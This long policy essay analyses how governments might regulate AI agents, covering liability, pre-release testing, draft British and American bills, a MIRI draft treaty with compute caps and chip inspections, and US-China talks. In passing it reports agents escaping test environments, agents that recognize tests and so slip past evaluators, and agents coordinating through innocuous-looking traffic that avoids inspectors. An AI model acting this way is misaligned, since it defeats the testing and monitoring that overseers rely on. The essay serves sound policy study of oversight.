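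Critics blame the July breach on poor engineering, and if they are right, OpenAI could already have to pay damages under ordinary negligence rules. Strict liability would make a difference when an agent does serious damage even though its developer was careful.

### Approval and compulsory delays

Regulators can also check systems before release, as they do with new medicines. A 2025 Senate bill by Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would require federal testing before deployment. Testers would pay special attention to systems that can work alone for long periods or modify themselves to escape human control, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*.

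How well this works depends on how accurate the tests are. Suppose a regulator examines 100 agents, of which 10 are dangerous, and its tests catch 80% of the dangerous ones but also wrongly fail 10% of the safe ones. It blocks eight dangerous agents and nine safe ones, and approves two dangerous ones. Those two are likely to be the agents best at recognizing a test, which is Cohen's concern. Approval before release would also have come too late in July, when OpenAI was still testing its agents. The Sanders and Casar bill would also require companies to submit plans before development, so officials could ask about the test network before anyone switched it on.

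Amodei wants the law to control the pace of development without stopping it. In November he proposed, among other rules, a much longer version of Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve its successors. If a company trains such a model every six months, a 14-day wait covers about 8% of the cycle, while a 90-day wait would cover about half.

This rule is much gentler than either bill. AI research that could bring a prison sentence under the British draft would only have to wait under Amodei's rule. A start date and an end date are also easier to check than a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence, particularly with outside evaluators on site. But the wait applies only to research on future models, so a company could still sell a new agent to everyone else on the first day. The law would also have to stop rival laboratories from buying access to the new model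 for their own research during the wait.

### When a law strengthens the norm

A criminal law can show engineers that society takes a norm seriously, but a badly written one may lead them to ignore it. If the American bill passed unchanged and prosecutors took no action over Claude Code, every programmer who used it would see that the ban wasn't enforced as written. An engineer later asked to build something much more dangerous might assume that the ban didn't apply to that either.

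The British draft partly addresses the problem of unclear rules. Before setting precautions, the minister must give Parliament an assessment of the threats, the evidence that each precaution works, and the reasons to think the rules restrict no more than necessary. The minister must review the assessment at least every six months. This gives developers specific rules to follow, though the rules could change halfway through a year-long project.

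Severe penalties deter companies only if officials can find violations. Take a company with £40 billion in annual turnover. The draft's maximum fine would be £4 billion, plus up to about £5.5 million for each day the offense continued. If agents earned the company £1 billion more than narrow systems, the £4 billion fine alone would deter it only if the chance of conviction were above 25%. Prison terms for executives would increase the deterrent, but they might also make juries less willing to convict. (The draft's penalty for ignoring precautions refers to the wrong subsection, a mistake that Parliament could easily fix.)

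The draft's inspection powers may therefore matter more than its life sentences. Inspectors could enter business premises, test a system without letting the company record the tests, and refer what they find to a minister who can suspend the work. Employees could report violations anonymously, and would be immune from prosecution if they reported in good faith and had taken reasonable steps to prevent the violations. Companies that reported their own accidents could also get some protection, which should lead to the disclosure of more incidents like the ones Anthropic found in its records.

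The first prosecutions would show people what the law means in practice. He Jiankui's conviction supported the norm against embryo editing because nobody doubted that he had broken it. The British draft could produce a much worse first case because its ban on automated AI research has no minimum size. A doctoral student who lets an agent redesign a small image classifier overnight could in theory face the same maximum sentence as the head of a large laboratory. A court would probably be lenient, but newspapers would report the charge before the sentence. Prosecutors who wanted to strengthen the norm would start with a large company that had ignored a warning, and a minimum size in the law would prevent them from starting with a small project like the student's.

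Support from only one party makes a law easy to repeal, and it can make compliance a sign of political loyalty. The Sanders and Casar bill comes from the progressive wing, although several employees of AI companies have endorsed it. But according to ExecutiveGov, ten House members from both parties asked their leaders in September to speed up other AI oversight bills, citing agents that had escaped their test environments. About 33 measures restricting data centers also passed in local votes in November, though Landes attributes them mainly to electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure.

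A ban can fail even when most politicians support it. When the United States banned the sale of alcohol in 1920, two-thirds of both chambers of Congress and 45 of the 48 states had approved the amendment. Millions of people kept drinking, and the country repealed the ban in 1933. Programmers who use coding agents every day may be just as unwilling to give them up. A law against unsupervised AI research would take much less away from them, because most programmers don't train AI models. It also wouldn't affect most of the agents that companies sell.

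## Getting other countries to join and checking that they comply

A national law doesn't stop foreign companies from building agents and selling access to them. A government that wants fewer sophisticated agents therefore needs other governments to adopt similar rules. It also needs a way to check that they enforce those rules.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, includes a draft treaty of fifteen articles. The treaty targets AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, not agents in general, but a treaty on agents would face most of the same problems and a few worse ones.

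### Who joins first

The United States and China would join first, because most leading developers are in those two countries. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped and nobody else did, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

Only members of the agreement could own chipmaking equipment or large clusters of AI chips, and they would normally refuse to sell either to outsiders. This would give other countries a strong incentive to sign as long as members control the supply. Taiwan, the home of TSMC, is a special case because of its dispute with China, but it could promise to follow the rules without signing, as it already does with the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty.

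In an appendix to *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre suggests that the United States act before any treaty exists by asking companies that are based there, do business there or use American-made chips to stop training above his cap. It would urge other countries to do the same and warn that it might lift the pause if they refused. In a stag hunt, a pause that has already begun is more convincing than a promise. But if the United States is six months ahead, as estimated, it would lose its lead by waiting longer than that for other countries to decide.

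A milder treaty might attract more members. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews proposals made since 2023 and recommends mandatory oversight of AI development above a compute threshold rather than a ban.

### What members would give up

The draft by Scher and colleagues sorts training runs by size:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| New model, above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
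| Above 10^22 FLOP but below those limits | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it on site |
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |

The limit of 10^24 is a tenth of the European threshold and a thousandth of Aguirre's cap. Companies could keep running the models they already have. A technical body could allow larger runs for uses it considers safe, such as medicine and self-driving cars. A full-scale Scientist AI would need such an exemption, which either the United States or China could veto.

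Scher and colleagues propose that anyone with a cluster of more than 16 H100s (16 cost about $500,000 in 2025) would have to keep it in a declared facility. Governments would have 120 days to list these clusters and would give 14 days' notice before anyone moved the chips. Owners would still own their chips and could use them remotely. The threshold is 16 because, on fairly optimistic assumptions, that many chips would take a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to perform 10^24.

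Better algorithms would weaken these limits, so the draft restricts research too. Governments would ban or supervise work that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or cheaper to train, that spreads training across unmonitored sites, or that improves AI chips. Members could not fund, teach or publish prohibited work. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed for a given result about sevenfold. As a precedent, they note that the United States has since 1946 treated information about making nuclear weapons as secret by default, even if a private citizen discovers it.

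Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery, would remain unrestricted, which would protect the enzyme laboratory. A better programming system would be harder to classify because it is a specific application but also a tool for AI research.

A member accused of cheating would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the treaty's executive council approved an inspection, the accused would have to open the site within 24 hours. The council could respond to a violation with closer monitoring, confiscation of chips or a call for sanctions. As a last resort, members could sabotage or bomb the facilities. A country could leave the treaty with a year's notice, but it would have to surrender or disable its large clusters first.

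A serious flaw in these inspection rules is that the United States and China could each block an inspection of their own sites. They would at first be the council's only members, and both would have to approve any inspection. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes against it. Scher and colleagues expect American and Chinese intelligence agencies to make their own checks as well, and a veto would look suspicious. But it would be simpler to take away the accused country's vote.

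### One developer for the whole world

*A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues at ControlAI, also begins with a ban. Its first phase is meant to prevent superintelligence for 20 years through licenses based on compute, a ban on AI that improves itself, and a requirement that developers justify the safety of their systems. In the second phase, countries would build institutions strong enough to survive rivalry between governments. The last phase is the development of transformative AI under human control.

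The plan and the draft treaty differ most on who may build advanced AI. The plan gives frontier development to a single international organization called GUARD. Under the draft treaty, the international body only approves and inspects, and a jointly monitored project would start after years of successful safety research, if at all.

GUARD would give governments a share in the results and researchers a legal place to work, and inspectors could concentrate on one laboratory. But whoever controlled GUARD would control the most capable AI in the world, and no rival could expose its mistakes. On LessWrong, a reader of *A Narrow Path* suggested that industry might support the plan more if GUARD could sell shares and subscriptions. But paying customers would probably want agents, which would put GUARD under pressure to build them.

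### Checking chips in four steps

Inspectors would have to find the chips, count them, learn what they are running and look for hidden sites. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, rated the technology for dozens of such measures. "High" means there is no technical obstacle, "medium" means real-world use would take significant effort, and "low" means nobody has a working prototype. They call the ratings preliminary. The last column adds what each step would intrude on.

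| Step | Works now (high) | Needs development | Intrudes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the chips | Tracking shipments through manufacturers and distributors | Inspecting chip factories (medium); verifying controls built into new chips (low) | Business records |
| Locate them | Periodic inspections of data centers | Moving chips into declared sites (medium); chips that report their own location (low) | Owners' control of their property; military secrecy |
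| Learn what they are running | Monitoring or restricting whole data centers | Monitoring through chips or software (both low) | Trade secrets and customers' data |
| Detect hidden sites | Espionage and whistleblowers | Monitoring consumer computers (low) | Privacy and national sovereignty |

New chips are the easiest to count because so few companies make the processors, and only two or three dominate the memory that AI chips need. Old chips are harder to count. Scher and colleagues think that smugglers had already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China by 2025. Even 100,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP in less than three hours, although they are under 1% of Epoch AI's estimate of the world's stock. A small error in the inspectors' count could therefore leave out enough chips for a run of that size.

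Large chip sites are easier to find than small ones because they use more power. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need at least 70 megawatts, and the power lines that supply them are visible in satellite images. Sixteen H100s need about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a home charger for an electric car. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably find sites with 10,000 chips, but they are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect difficulty with those below 100. Under their proposal, governments would start monitoring the largest clusters on the first day and have two years to find the smallest. Inspectors might also visit aluminum smelters, which use about as much power as large clusters, to check that nobody had turned one into a data center.

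**Learning what the chips are running** is possible to some extent because training currently requires chips to exchange far more data than inference does. If inspectors connect the chips with slow cables, the owner can run a model but can hardly train one. Inspectors can also repeat part of a declared job and check whether the results match. If they still can't tell what the chips are running, the draft requires the owner to switch them off, which is easy to verify but very expensive. Controls inside the chips would be less disruptive, but Scher and colleagues expect them to take two to five years to develop. Constant surveillance of industrial sites has a precedent in the International Atomic Energy Agency, which monitors nuclear sites with more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals, but monitoring a data center could also expose its customers' private messages.

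**Detecting hidden sites** depends mostly on people sharing what they know. The draft offers whistleblowers and their families asylum, and inspectors could interview the technicians who install cooling systems. The draft also allows 20 surprise inspections per country per year. If a secret cluster could be at any of 500 sites and inspectors chose 20 at random, they would have a 4% chance of finding it that year. If tips narrowed the list to 40 sites, the chance would be 50%. In the earlier game between two developers, a penalty five times as large as the gain from cheating worked only if the chance of detection was above 20%. Good intelligence could therefore raise the chance of detection enough for the treaty to deter cheating.

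### Why agents are harder to check

All these steps work best against large training runs, but someone can build an agent without training anything. A leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 processors to train but only a few to run (Barnett, *The Closing Window*, 2026).

The draft treaty leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. Sixteen H100s have 1.28 terabytes of memory, and the largest open models take up about one terabyte, so anyone with such a cluster could run one of these models in an agent scaffold. If each agent needs 4 × 10^13 FLOP per second, as estimated earlier, the cluster has enough processing power for about 160 of them. Eight such clusters, which would cost about $4 million in total, could run as many agents as took part in the Hugging Face incident. Using all eight for one job would break the draft's rules, but this could be hard to detect because the agents could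 coordinate through text messages that look like ordinary internet traffic.

The owner could also train the model further, using up to 10^22 FLOP without telling anyone. That might be enough to make it a noticeably better agent.

An inspector who confirms that the chips in a monitored data center are only doing inference still doesn't know whether they are answering questions or running agents, because the same model produces the same kind of text in both cases. To tell the difference, the inspector would have to see which tools the model can use and how long it works without a human decision. This means reading customers' records, which is much more intrusive than measuring data traffic between chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that checking whether someone is creating a new AI is much easier than checking whether an existing one is doing something dangerous.

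A treaty on agents would probably have to rely on national laws. Each member would limit how agents operate without supervision in its own country, and foreign inspectors would check samples of records at large data centers to see whether it enforced the limit. Because most AI chips are in relatively few large sites, these inspections could cover most commercial agents. They would miss private clusters, and they would be weak against a government that ran agents for its own military, since that government would decide what the inspectors could see.

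### How governments could lose the option

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, August 2026) asks whether governments that decide to restrain AI in the future will still be able to. It assumes that they would use a system like the one in the draft treaty, which Barnett helped to write. It describes four groups of developments, 15 in total, that could prevent governments from restraining AI, and rates how hard each development would be to reverse.

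- **Chips spread too widely.** Smugglers and legitimate sellers could supply so many small buyers that nobody could find all the chips. Governments that expected a ban might also stockpile them. Barnett considers this difficult to reverse.
- **Training gets too cheap.** Estimates of how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls range from threefold to 60-fold a year. Barnett considers this almost impossible to reverse, because nobody can make researchers forget a method.
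- **Someone builds a very dangerous model.** The developer could delete it but couldn't prove to other countries that no copies remained. Governments would then have to monitor every small cluster able to run it. This, too, is almost impossible to reverse.
- **Politics gets in the way.** Economies could come to depend on AI, or the United States and China could go to war. Barnett thinks that some political obstacles, such as company lobbying and countries' refusal to allow inspections, are reversible.

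The range for the second group is very wide. Today 16 H100s need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. After two years of threefold progress a year, they could match that result in about 81 days. With 60-fold progress a year, they could do so in under five hours, and the exemption for small clusters would no longer make sense.

Barnett gives no deadline for governments to act. He argues that nobody knows where the points of no return are, and that governments may recognize one only after passing it. He therefore recommends steps that cost relatively little now. Governments could find out where existing chips are, require new ones to report their location, and encourage small users to rent computing power instead of buying chips. They could also keep chip manufacturing concentrated in a few places and share the locations of major data centers with rivals.

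The argument is persuasive about the direction of change, since several of these trends are hard to undo. It is less useful for judging how urgent the problem is, because someone could make the same argument in almost any year. But the recommended steps would also help with many weaker policies, so a government doesn't need to be sure about the deadline before taking them.

Part of the window may already have closed under Barnett's own definition of a catastrophically dangerous model, which includes any model that can substantially help to develop a more harmful one. He assumes that no existing model qualifies, but METR's finding about the cause of Anthropic's recent acceleration casts doubt on that. For agents, part of the window has certainly closed, because nobody can recall the open models that people have already downloaded, but governments can still influence how capable the next open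 models are.

### Talks and commitments in late 2026

American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade consultations in September, in exchanges that China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described as candid and constructive. Later that month, Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold a continuing dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

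The incident channel is the closest thing to a commitment. If an American agent escaped from a test and attacked a Chinese hospital, a quick warning through it could keep China from mistaking the accident for an act of war. But the channel doesn't require either country to prevent such accidents.

The rest is still under discussion. On 10 November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi planned to meet in Shenzhen about a week later and were expected to meet again in Miami in December. Bessent also warned against illusions about the two countries' differences. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that Trump was reluctant in September to accept new guardrails. The two governments had announced nothing by then that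 limited training, chips or agents.

The United States and China already have one understanding about autonomy. In 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This restricts a very narrow kind of agent and includes no inspections. Both sides probably gave up little by agreeing to it, since neither seemed eager to let a machine make that decision.

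The September discussions at the United Nations produced proposals but no binding limits. Altman's condition for training new systems and Trump's promise to encourage superintelligence were nearly opposite policies, and neither speech was binding.

Scher and colleagues describe a six-stage path to their treaty. The second stage includes a secure line between the two governments, yearly confidential reports on the most powerful systems, and advance notice of large training runs. Binding limits come in the third. The incident channel is therefore a reasonable start, but neither country has yet had to give up anything it wants.

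### Objections to a treaty

Critics can point to the Soviet biological weapons program as evidence that a government may sign a treaty and cheat on a huge scale. Scher and colleagues reply that a secret AI project would need thousands of chips and people with very scarce skills. They estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff and that only hundreds are critical, so other countries might notice if the best ones disappeared. This is a fairly good answer for large training runs, but they concede that a few researchers with ordinary computers could explore a different approach to AI without attracting attention. A small team building scaffolds could also go unnoticed.

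Keeping track of researchers raises a second objection. Under the draft, American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, monitor where they work and place auditors in some organizations. The researcher's own government could attend the interview to prevent abuse, but a Chinese scientist might hesitate to report a violation with a Chinese official in the room. Governments could also offer researchers other work, as an international center founded in 1994 did for former Soviet weapons scientists to keep them from selling their skills.

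How much surveillance a treaty needs depends on what it restricts. Watching 5,000 specialists is intrusive but feasible. A ban on research into better scaffolds would require watching far more people, because many of the world's 47 million professional software developers could write a scaffold. Regulating the companies that run agents on a large scale would be better than restricting that research.

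Smaller countries might object that the treaty gives the United States and China too much power, since the two could agree on amendments that would bind every other member. Scher and colleagues answer that these countries already dominate AI, that a small council can act quickly, and that it could admit new members. They also argue that the alternative is worse, because one to ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence if there is no treaty. This will persuade someone who expects a controllable superintelligence soon, but someone who doubts that would see two governments gaining a veto over much of the world's computing, possibly for decades.

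Enforcement could also start a war. Under the draft treaty, members promise not to treat a justified attack on an illegal AI project as aggression. The attacker must publicly explain its purpose, say when it will stop, and not seize territory. But countries outside the treaty have made no such promise, and a member might break its own if attacked. Scher and colleagues cite the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iran's nuclear facilities in 2025 as a precedent. They also acknowledge that sanctions failed to stop North Korea, which left the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty, from building nuclear weapons. The threat of force would be least believable between the United States and China, which both have nuclear weapons and together have most of the leading AI developers.

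Governments are even less likely to bomb a data center for running commercial agents, such as coding agents that work overnight, so a treaty on agents would have to rely on trade sanctions and the threat of losing access to chips.
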